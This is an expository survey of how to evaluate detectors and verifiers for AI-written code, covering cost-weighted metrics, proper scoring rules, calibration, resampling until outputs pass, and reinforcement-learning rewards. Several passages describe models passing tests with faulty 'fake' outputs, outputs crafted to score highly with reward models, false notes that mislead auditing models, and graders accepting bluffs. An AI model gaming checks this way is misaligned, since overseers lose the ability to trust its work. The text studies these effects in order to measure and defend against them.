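In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) argue that security benchmarks should rank tools by F3. They tested 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects, with 676 labelled vulnerabilities and 120 pieces of safe code that look suspicious. They reason that a false alarm takes an analyst some minutes, but a missed vulnerability can lead to a data breach. They reject F1 and Youden's index because, in their view, both treat the two errors as equally serious.

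Their company makes Kolega.Dev, one of the scanners, and whether it ranks first depends on the choice of metric. They disclose this and have released the labels, the scanner outputs and the scoring code.

| | Kolega.Dev | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.388 | 0.785 |
| Recall | 0.809 | 0.498 |
| F1 | 52.4 (6th) | 60.9 (1st) |
| F2 | 66.5 (1st) | 53.7 (2nd) |
| F3 | 73.0 (1st) | 51.7 (2nd) |

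The costs can be calculated from precision and recall. Kolega.Dev missed about 129 vulnerabilities and raised about 863 false alarms, while Sonnet missed about 339 and raised about 92. Kolega.Dev therefore has the lower total cost if a missed vulnerability is weighted more than about 3.7 times as heavily as a false alarm. Its first place on these projects does not depend on an extreme weighting, since a ratio of four is enough to put it ahead of Sonnet.

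The result is less likely to hold for ordinary software. The projects contain about 20,000 lines of code, with one vulnerability for every 30 lines, and Pellew and Raza acknowledge that production code typically has fewer. If vulnerabilities were ten times rarer, and each scanner kept the same recall and the same number of false alarms per line, the break-even ratio would rise to about 37. Sonnet would then score higher even on F3, by about 46 to 36. Clean code might trigger fewer false alarms than these projects do, which would make the effect smaller, but the benchmark has no clean code to test this on.

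Two scoring rules also affect the comparison. A finding that matches no labelled entry counts as a false alarm, even if it is a real vulnerability that the labellers overlooked. Sonnet finished only 23 of the 26 projects, and all vulnerabilities in the other three count as missed.

The argument for F3 also has weaknesses. Youden's index gives a missed vulnerability and a false alarm equal weight only if the sample has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe items. On RealVuln's labelled entries alone, one false alarm would count for more than five missed vulnerabilities.

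Pellew and Raza also argue that a defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. If so, halving the number of missed flaws may not make a system any safer. RealVuln's projects have 26 vulnerabilities on average, and a scanner that finds each with a probability of 0.809, independently of the others, finds all 26 about 0.4% of the time. This is a reason to measure how often a scanner finds every flaw, which F3 does not measure.

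Finally, they state that a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. This is true if protection means only the number of vulnerabilities found. But if one function in 500 is vulnerable, the first tool raises about 190 extra false alarms for each extra vulnerability it finds. Like Pellew and Raza, Ding and colleagues reject F1, but for the opposite reason. They think it hides how many false alarms a tool raises when vulnerabilities are rare. The two groups have different code in mind, and neither derives its metric from measured costs.

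### Detectors that read misleading evidence

All these figures describe a detector under the conditions of the test. A language model that audits code often receives notes from another tool, and its missed-fault rate may rise if they are wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this effect on pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, each a vulnerable version and its fix.

They gave a model the same function with different notes from a static analyser. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, or false alarms that a fixed function lacked a check it had.

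Accuracy alone cannot show how far the notes misled a model. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable does badly on fixed functions, but a false alarm can hardly make it worse. Liu and Gao therefore compare verdicts under false notes with verdicts under true notes about the same operations:

assurance shift = P("safe" with false assurance) − P("safe" with true notes)

alarm shift = P("vulnerable" with false alarm) − P("vulnerable" with true notes)

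asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift is computed on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on fixed ones. Both shifts are zero for a model whose verdicts don't change with the claims in the notes, even if it gives one answer far more often than the other. The asymmetry is zero if false assurances and false alarms change a model's verdicts equally.

False assurances misled the models more easily than false alarms did. Deepseek-chat found 75% of vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. On fixed functions, false alarms raised its accuracy from 67% to 79%. It usually looked for the check reported as missing and found it. Liu and Gao then set their hypothesis in advance and tested seven more models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The mean asymmetry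 was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

The models often failed to check assurances they could refute. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. In a test on 300 new pairs, giving it these results before the audit raised the share of vulnerable functions it found despite false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Rewording the notes as claims to verify had seemed to help even more in an early test, but the gain did not recur on new functions.

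A model's strong leaning toward one answer still limits how much notes can change its verdict. Qwen-plus calls most functions vulnerable, and false assurances did not seem to affect it on the first set of functions, but they lowered its detection rate from 89% to 78% on another set. A careful reader could refute these fabricated notes from the function alone, and wrong notes from real tools may be harder to spot. The result matters for fake positives because a producer may be able to write comments or reports that the detector reads. If so, a test with only accurate notes would understate the missed-fault rate.

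### A minimum report

The most useful thing to publish is the four counts at the chosen threshold. From these, readers can calculate the total cost at any ratio, as well as accuracy, every F-score and Youden's index. They cannot recover the counts from any one of those figures. For detector A, a minimum report could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outputs examined | 1,000 that passed the test suite, with the name of the producer, the labelling method and the number of undecided cases |
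| Counts | 90 faults caught, 10 missed; 180 correct outputs flagged, 720 accepted |
| Threshold | Its value, and the separate data used to choose it |
| Base rate | 10% in the sample, and the rate expected in use |
| Cost ratio | 5.2 to 9, depending on how many missed faults reach users |
| Break-even ratios | Cheaper than detector B above 5.4 (about 4 to 9 with sampling error); cheaper than rejecting everything below 72 |
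| Fixed limits | If the use sets a cap on one error rate, the other error rate at that cap |
| Misleading evidence | Assurance shift and alarm shift, if the detector reads notes or comments that could be false |

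## Scoring verdicts given as probabilities

The four counts describe a detector at one threshold. A detector that reports the probability that an output is wrong lets each user choose a threshold, so an evaluation has to test the probabilities themselves. AUROC can't do this because it would stay the same if a detector halved all its probabilities, but a user with a 10% threshold would start accepting outputs with a 19% chance of being wrong.

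### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let q be the reported probability that an output is wrong. The two most common scores are penalties, so lower is better:

| | Output is wrong | Output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Logarithmic score | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |

A reported 10% probability that an output is wrong has a Brier penalty of 0.81 if the output is wrong and 0.01 if it is correct. The corresponding logarithmic penalties are 2.30 and 0.11. An evaluator averages the penalties over the outputs in the sample.

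The Brier score rewards honest reports. If a forecaster believes that the probability of a fault is p but reports q, then

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a score proper if no other report scores better on average than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper.

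Other reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) gives the example of the absolute difference between the reported probability, q, and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. For a forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.8q. This is lowest at q = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting no risk at all. Among powers of the absolute difference, only the square is proper.

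The logarithmic score is much stricter than the Brier score about small probabilities. If an output is wrong, reporting a 0.1% probability that it is wrong gets a Brier penalty of 0.998, and reporting 1% gets nearly the same penalty, 0.980. The logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 4.6, and reporting exactly zero gets an infinite penalty. This strictness is useful if faults are rare and very harmful, but a single overconfident report can dominate the average.

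### Multiplying the penalty for faulty outputs

Suppose that a missed fault does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. An obvious way to reflect this is to multiply the Brier penalty by 9 when the output is wrong. The expected penalty becomes

9p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

(1 − p)q = 9p(1 − q)

q = 9p / (1 + 8p)

A forecaster who believes 10% therefore does best to report 0.9 / 1.8, or 50%.

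| Believed probability of a fault | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

The best report multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. Multiplying the logarithmic penalty by 9 leads to the same formula.

A user who doesn't know about the distortion will apply the weighting twice. If a missed fault is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for rejecting an output is a 10% probability of a fault. But a reported 10% corresponds to an actual estimate of about 1.2%, so the user rejects outputs as if a missed fault were 81 times as bad. Someone who knows the multiplier can undo the distortion, provided the detector has adapted to the score exactly. The score would still be a poor way to compare detectors, because it ranks a detector that inflates its probabilities above an equally informative one that reports them accurately.

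### Putting more weight on some thresholds

A sound asymmetric score starts from the decisions that people make with the probabilities. Take a user who flags an output whenever the reported probability is above a threshold c, and charge the detector as follows:

- 1 − c if the output is wrong and the user accepts it
- c if the output is correct and the user flags it

The cost ratio is (1 − c)/c, which is 9 at a threshold of 10%. Flagging has the lower expected loss exactly when the true probability is above c, so an honest report leads to the better decision at every threshold. Any average of these losses over many thresholds with nonnegative weights is therefore also proper.

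Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) introduced a method that covers all proper scores and all simple choices between two actions. Buja and colleagues use Schervish's theorem to describe essentially every proper score as a weighted average of threshold losses. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein interprets the theorem in practical terms, as saying that averaging the losses from the decisions someone might base on a probability produces a proper score.

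The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as high at 1% as at 50%. Both weightings are symmetric around 50%, and a score becomes asymmetric when its weighting is asymmetric.

Buja and colleagues propose a family of weights that an evaluator can concentrate around any threshold. One member, (1 − c)⁸, has an average threshold of 10% and puts 87% of its weight below 20%. Rescaled, it gives these penalties:

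- 9(1 − q)¹⁰ if the output is wrong
- 1 − 10(1 − q)⁹ + 9(1 − q)¹⁰ if the output is correct

The largest possible penalties are 9 for a wrong output and 1 for a correct one, the same as for the multiplied Brier score. The difference is in what the score encourages. For a forecaster who believes 10%, the expected penalties are:

| Score | Reporting 10% | Reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.09 | 0.25 |
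| Brier, multiplied by 9 for wrong outputs | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Weighted towards low thresholds | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Only the multiplied score favours the false report.

The weights determine which inaccuracies matter. Reporting a 2% risk as 15% and reporting a 60% risk as 73% both raise the expected Brier penalty by 0.017. The first error raises the expected weighted penalty by 0.32, but the second raises it by only 0.0001. A user who rejects outputs with a reported risk above 10% would wrongly reject the first output, but would reject the second with or without the error.

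A proper score uses the detector's own probabilities, whereas the H-measure uses the best threshold for each detector at every cost ratio. A proper score therefore also penalises a detector that ranks outputs well but assigns inaccurate probabilities to faults.

### Winkler's asymmetric scores

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, wanted asymmetry for a different reason. Under the usual scores, a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worst, on average, when the true probability is one-half, so results from different situations are hard to compare. For example, a detector that reports the overall error rate for every output doesn't distinguish between outputs, but its Brier score is about 0.02 if 2% of outputs are wrong and 0.25 if half are.

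Winkler's scores measure improvement over a reference probability c, such as the base rate. Higher is better, and the quadratic version is

score = [(y − c)² − (y − q)²] / T

where y is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. T is (1 − c)² if the report is above c and c² if it is below. Reporting c always scores 0, and a certain report that turns out right scores 1.

With a reference of 10%, the penalties for being wrong are very unequal:

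| Report | Score if the output is wrong | Score if the output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −15.04 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.80 | −0.43 |

The score is still proper. It amounts to a threshold-weighted score in which each threshold below 10% has 81 times the weight of each one above. Winkler applied the quadratic version to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

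Evaluators use the reference to measure how much the forecaster adds to what everyone already knew. It need not be related to costs. Setting it to the base rate gives low thresholds more weight when faults are rare, which is the same problem as with Youden's index.

### Costs in the score or in the threshold

The alternative is to keep a symmetric proper score and let each user set a decision threshold based on how much each kind of error matters to them. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) shows how one probability can serve different users. Its detector estimates the probability that an AI model invented a software package, and gives `pyzenith` 30%. A team that automatically blocks packages above 50% would let it through, while a team that uses flags to choose packages for review would send it to a person.

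This arrangement is usually better when a detector has many users or when costs may change, because a new cost ratio requires only a new threshold, without retraining or rescoring the detector.

When the cost ratio is roughly known, a threshold-weighted score is better than the Brier score for choosing between imperfect detectors. One detector may be better at separating 2% risks from 15% risks, and another at separating 60% risks from 90% risks. The Brier score could favour the second, although a user with a 10% threshold needs the first. Averaging over a range of thresholds also reduces the effect of small errors in the cost estimate.

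Buja and colleagues expect weighting thresholds in training to help most when the model is too simple to fit the true probabilities everywhere, as linear models often are. Flexible models benefit less. With a weighted score, the user still applies the cost-based threshold to the probabilities, because true probabilities still get the best expected score.

### Scoring "I don't know"

A model that answers questions or writes code may express its confidence only by answering or declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model a confidence target t and scoring it as follows:

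- 1 point for a correct answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

If the model's probability of being correct is p and the target is t, answering scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is above t. At a target of 90%, for example, the model should answer only if the chance of a fault is below 10%. The penalty is the ratio of the points lost for a wrong answer to the points gained for a correct one. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (At 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

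Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding tests for hallucination (plausible but false statements) will not be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

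They also want the target stated in the instructions. One model can then adjust to each target and be best at all of them, whereas with a hidden penalty, a cautious model could be best at some penalties and a bold one at others. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deliberately does not tell the systems it tests about the penalty, and it measures how the products behave as sold. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only above 80% confidence.

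A model may not respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions and never abstained. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% at baseline and on 20.76% when the penalty was 100. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%, yet no model's baseline accuracy on these questions was above 74%.

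Training on a penalty is another option, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty corresponds to a single confidence threshold. The same limit applies to evaluation, so testing at several targets is more informative. Multiplying the score at each target t by 1 − t before averaging makes the average a threshold-weighted proper score.

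None of this helps if the grader accepts fakes, because the penalty applies only to errors that the grader recognises. The model therefore gains by answering whenever its probability of passing is above t. The `2 * x` function earns the full point at any target. Kalai and colleagues warn that language-model graders may mark a bluff as correct.

### Calibration of code verifiers

A detector is calibrated if, of the outputs it gives a 10% chance of being wrong, 10% are wrong, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the reported probabilities into bins and averages the gap between the reported and actual rates. A detector can get a perfect ECE of zero by giving every output the base rate. Schervish adds that calibration concerns the long run, so it is unsuitable for comparing forecasters on the forecasts made so far. A proper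 score measures both calibration and the ability to tell faulty outputs from correct ones.

Coding agents are often badly calibrated when they judge finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed patches for 100 software tasks. Reviewers based on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average success probability of 73%, but only 35% of the patches succeeded. Reviewers were more likely to overrate a failing attempt than to underrate a successful one. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions for failing attempts were at least 70%, while 11% of predictions for successful attempts were below 30%.

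Correcting the probabilities was easy but gained little. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities, reduced the GPT reviewer's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the reviewer's AUROC was only 0.58, and Platt scaling can't raise it because it preserves the order of the scores. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports a similar result for four smaller models. After recalibration, their probabilities were little more informative than the overall pass rate. None of the 17 confidence measures taken while the models wrote code reached an AUROC of 0.70.

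Poor calibration may also matter when a verifier supplies training rewards. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best of several patches, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The coding model improved smoothly when trained with the first, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The first verifier had about a third of the second's calibration error, but its AUROC was also 0.095 higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

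In another of their experiments, the mix of training examples affected calibration (measured by ECE) far more than ranking (measured by AUROC). A verifier trained on two successful attempts for every failed one had an AUROC of 0.805 and an ECE of 0.080. With eight failed attempts for every successful one, the AUROC was 0.778 and the ECE was 0.349. A mismatch in base rates probably explains part of the difference in calibration.

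### Calibration among passing outputs

These three studies define success by test results, so they don't show whether the probabilities are calibrated among outputs that pass the tests. In the earlier example, the producer's 1,000 programs included 500 that failed the tests, 100 fakes and 400 correct programs. A detector that reports a 60% chance of a fault for every program is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but only 20% of the passing programs are wrong. A detector that predicts the test results perfectly would report 0% for all 500 passing programs, and a study that used test results as labels would find no calibration error.

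Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) provide the closest evidence in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*. They asked three models how likely their own code was to be secure, then ran functional tests and exploits against it. Code that passes the functional tests but has an exploitable flaw is a fake positive with respect to those tests. The models were overconfident, but their calibration on small, self-contained tasks improved when the researchers kept only code that passed the functional tests.

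Part of that improvement comes from removing code that failed its functional tests, which raises the share of secure programs without any better judgement by the models. The prompt told the models to assume that the code passed these tests, but the scoring counted all code that failed them as insecure. On larger projects, where the results included failing code, 70–83% of patches were rated at least 80% likely to be secure but counted as insecure.

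Code verifiers have therefore not been shown to be well calibrated on outputs that pass the check, so an evaluator has to measure their calibration on labelled outputs that passed. This takes a large sample where the reported risks are low. If 6 of 300 outputs with a reported risk near 2% turn out to be wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. At a cost ratio of 49, where the threshold is 2%, that range includes both rates at which the outputs are worth accepting and rates at which they are worth rejecting.

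Labels from ordinary use can help keep the probabilities up to date. The package detector's 30% for `pyzenith` comes from a formula that treats past experience as 3 real faults in 10 flags. If a reviewer finds the package legitimate, the estimate for later flags of the same kind becomes 3/11, or 27%. After 20 false alarms and no real faults, it would be 3/30, or 10%. Checking the low probabilities still requires labels for a random sample of unflagged outputs.

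## Counting missed faults when outputs are resampled until they pass

The error rates so far describe outputs that a check or detector examines once each. A developer can also have a model attempt the same task many times and keep an output that passes, which gives the check many chances to miss a fault. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) argued for this method in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But an issue counted as solved if at least one patch passed the project's tests, so the 56% includes any issues for which every passing patch was faulty.

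### Why more attempts cannot remove the fakes

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the check accepts every correct output and a share f of wrong ones. An attempt then produces a correct pass with probability p and a fake with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the check rejects the output and the model tries again with the same odds, so

share of passes that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

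With p = 20% and f = 10%, the share is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08), or 71%. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts only make it more likely that something passes:

| Attempts allowed | Correct output | Fake | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 2 | 34% | 14% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 71% | 29% | 0% |

The check's missed-fault rate is 10% in every row, yet up to 29% of tasks end with a faulty output. Evaluations of systems that resample should therefore report faults per task as well as per attempt.

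If a correct output adds 1 and a faulty one subtracts r, an output that passes is worth 0.71 − 0.29r on average. (Here r equals the cost ratio if a false alarm means losing the correct output altogether.) When r is above about 2.5, this value is negative and the best number of attempts is zero. When r is below that and attempts themselves subtract nothing, more attempts always help in this simple case, because every pass is worth the same on average.

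Accuracy may stay far below the ceiling when a check rarely misses faults. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that after N attempts, a check with missed-fault rate f loses at most N × f in accuracy compared with a check that never misses a fault. With ten attempts and a missed-fault rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

### Why late passes are worse

Real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of 1,000 tasks are easy (p = 60%) and half are hard (p = 2%), with f still at 10%. Then 94% of passes are correct on easy tasks, but only 17% are on hard ones. Easy tasks also pass sooner, so after four attempts only 8 of them have not passed, compared with 303 hard ones.

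| Attempt | Correct passes | Fakes | Share of passes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 310 | 69 | 82% |
| 2nd | 117 | 50 | 70% |
| 3rd | 47 | 41 | 53% |
| 4th | 21 | 35 | 38% |
| 5th | 11 | 30 | 27% |

Another attempt is worth making only if the correct outputs it adds outweigh the faulty ones that pass. If a missed fault does as much harm as a correct output does good, the best limit is three attempts. The best limit falls to two when the harm is twice the benefit, one when it is four times, and zero when it is more than about 4.5 times. Unlimited attempts are worthwhile only if the harm is less than about a fifth of the benefit.

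Averaging success rates hides this effect. Putting the average success rate of 31% into the formula gives a ceiling of 82%, but the true ceiling for this mix is 55%. Iyengar reports a similar gap in real data on how often a model finds at least one correct answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct answer to 96% of them, but the measured success rates give only 61%.

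### Evidence from HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed both effects in AI-written code. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to determine which outputs passed, and the extended test suites to determine which were correct. For each model, they had at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

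Weaker models had a larger share of faulty outputs among those that passed. For several of these models, the share of passing outputs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts could have raised their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

For HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues then scored a correct output as 1, no passing output as 0, and a faulty output that passed as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They shuffled the samples 1,000 times and recorded the average score for each limit on attempts. The best limit was often below ten. With a loss of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the loss was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

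They explain the results with a model of easy and hard tasks like the one above. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks were easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest had a success rate of 13%. The tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. These figures imply that the best limit is two attempts if a fault does as much harm as a correct output does good, and one attempt if it does twice as much harm.

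The size of the effect varied by model. The share of fakes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed were correct.

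The labels may also overstate the number of fakes, because the extended suites can reject correct programs, as Gupta and Joshi's MBPP figures show. Stroebl and colleagues assume that the suites are right, and point out that any faults the suites miss would widen the gap. They removed dozens of tasks with visibly broken tests, which reduces the number of correct programs rejected but may not eliminate the problem.

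### What a false alarm costs when the model can try again

If the check never accepts a wrong output, a false alarm only leads to another attempt. When 20% of outputs are correct, a check that rejects half of the correct ones raises the average number of attempts from five to ten, but every output that passes is still correct.

If the check also misses faults, false alarms lower the ceiling, because they remove correct outputs and leave the fakes. With a false-alarm rate of e, Iyengar's general formula gives

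share of passes that are correct = p(1 − e) / (p(1 − e) + (1 − p)f)

In the first example, raising the false-alarm rate from 0 to 10% lowers the ceiling from 71% to 69%, while raising the missed-fault rate from 10% to 20% instead lowers it to 56%. For a given p, the ceiling depends only on the ratio f / (1 − e), so doubling the missed-fault rate lowers the ceiling as much as rejecting half of the correct outputs.

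The same ratio determines whether a vote among several model judges helps. Iyengar compared one vote with a majority of nine. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, nine votes raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ratio got slightly worse, and final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight available judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the model had 64 attempts.

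False alarms do more harm when few attempts are available. Iyengar analysed an agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, with a language model estimating the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, rejecting patches rated below 50% lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Using no filter worked better for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. However, this measure treats a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad, so the filter gets no credit for the faults it stops.

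Extra attempts are also useless if the check rejects every correct solution to a task, because only faulty ones can then pass. A test could cause this by requiring a function name that the task never mentions. Stroebl and colleagues consider this possible but are unsure whether it happens in practice. Tests tied to one particular fix, like those Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove, could have this effect.

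### Choosing the output with the highest score

When a detector gives scores, a developer can resample until an output scores above a threshold, or generate a fixed number of outputs and keep the best. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that on any one task the two methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows:

limiting accuracy = s × p / (s × p + 1 − p)

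Here s is the slope of the ROC curve where the missed-fault rate is close to zero. It measures how many times more likely a correct output is to pass the strictest thresholds than a wrong one. At p = 20%, the limit is 71% for a slope of 10 and 93% for a slope of 50. If some correct outputs score above every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

The AUROC does not determine this slope. Of the two earlier detectors with an AUROC of 0.90, one scores 10% of wrong outputs above every correct one, and the other scores 10% of correct outputs below every wrong one. If 20% of outputs are correct and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, the accuracy is:

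| Outputs generated | Some wrong outputs score highest | Some correct outputs score lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 47% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 86% |
| 50 | 2% | over 99% |

With two outputs, accuracy depends only on p and the AUROC, so the detectors are equally accurate. With fifty, one is nearly perfect and the other almost always picks a fake. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that results with few samples cannot predict results with many. In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two verifiers performed equally well with few samples but differently with more. A detector meant for heavy resampling therefore needs testing with the number of samples used in practice, or on enough wrong outputs to measure the top of its score range.

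Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why accuracy can rise at first and then fall. The method picks a correct output only if the best-scoring correct output beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, and correct outputs have the higher average but wrong ones vary more. The average decides the contest among a few samples, but among many the more variable group produces the highest score. The turning point is roughly

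N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, accuracy starts to fall at around 260 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.4 instead, it starts to fall at about 23.

The pattern seems to be common. Yano and colleagues applied six reward models (models trained to score answers) to sets of 10,000 responses to mathematics and programming problems. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. The researchers also tested a rule that estimates the turning point from unlabelled scores and stops sampling there. It improved accuracy when oversampling would have reduced it, but not when accuracy kept rising. The rule relies on the higher-scoring group being the correct one, so it could fail against a producer that has learned to write wrong responses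 that score highly.

### Whether stronger models change the picture

A smaller share of a stronger model's passing outputs are wrong, but the check also catches a smaller share of its wrong outputs. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of passing outputs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar means the share of wrong outputs that pass, or the missed-fault rate, which rises.

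Both trends can hold at once. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, with those two missed-fault rates. Then 88% of the weak model's passing outputs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. Someone who applied the weak model's missed-fault rate to the strong model would expect 99.8%, and would underestimate the number of faulty outputs that pass by a factor of twenty. The missed-fault rate therefore needs to be measured again when the model changes.

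The HumanEval evidence is not independent because Iyengar reused samples released by Stroebl and colleagues. Its strongest model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs for competition problems from CodeContests, and the missed-fault rate again rose with the model's ability, though this test covered only three models. Checks that give scores may avoid the effect by adjusting the threshold for acceptance, which a pass-or-fail test suite doesn't have. Most of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a stronger model at a fixed threshold, but the pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each model to accept 90% of its correct answers.

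Resampling also helps stronger models less. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's scores barely changed with the number of attempts, because it solved most tasks either right away or hardly ever. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a similar limit for questions about videos. When a majority vote among the sampled answers was right more than about 87% of the time, none of the tested verifiers beat the vote.

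## Measuring a check that a model is trained to pass

Resampling leaves the model unchanged, so a fake that passes the check is no more likely to appear in later samples. Reinforcement learning updates the model after each batch of verdicts, making it more likely to produce outputs like those that passed, including fakes. The check's error rates can therefore change during training even if the check stays the same.

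### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Many developers train coding models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task.
2. The check gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
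4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

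### Random errors shrink the signal by J

Suppose the check's errors are random, so that it rejects any correct answer with probability e and accepts any wrong answer with probability f. Then

average reward of a correct answer = 1 − e

average reward of a wrong answer = f

difference = 1 − e − f = J

Subtracting the group average removes whatever reward correct and wrong answers have in common, so only Youden's index, J, is left to distinguish them. With a missed-fault rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. With the two rates swapped, they earn 0.9 and 0.2. J is 0.7 in both cases, so an extra percentage point of either error reduces the signal by the same amount.

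*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same relationship under the stated assumption that the error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct. This assumption fails if certain stock phrases can sway the judge.

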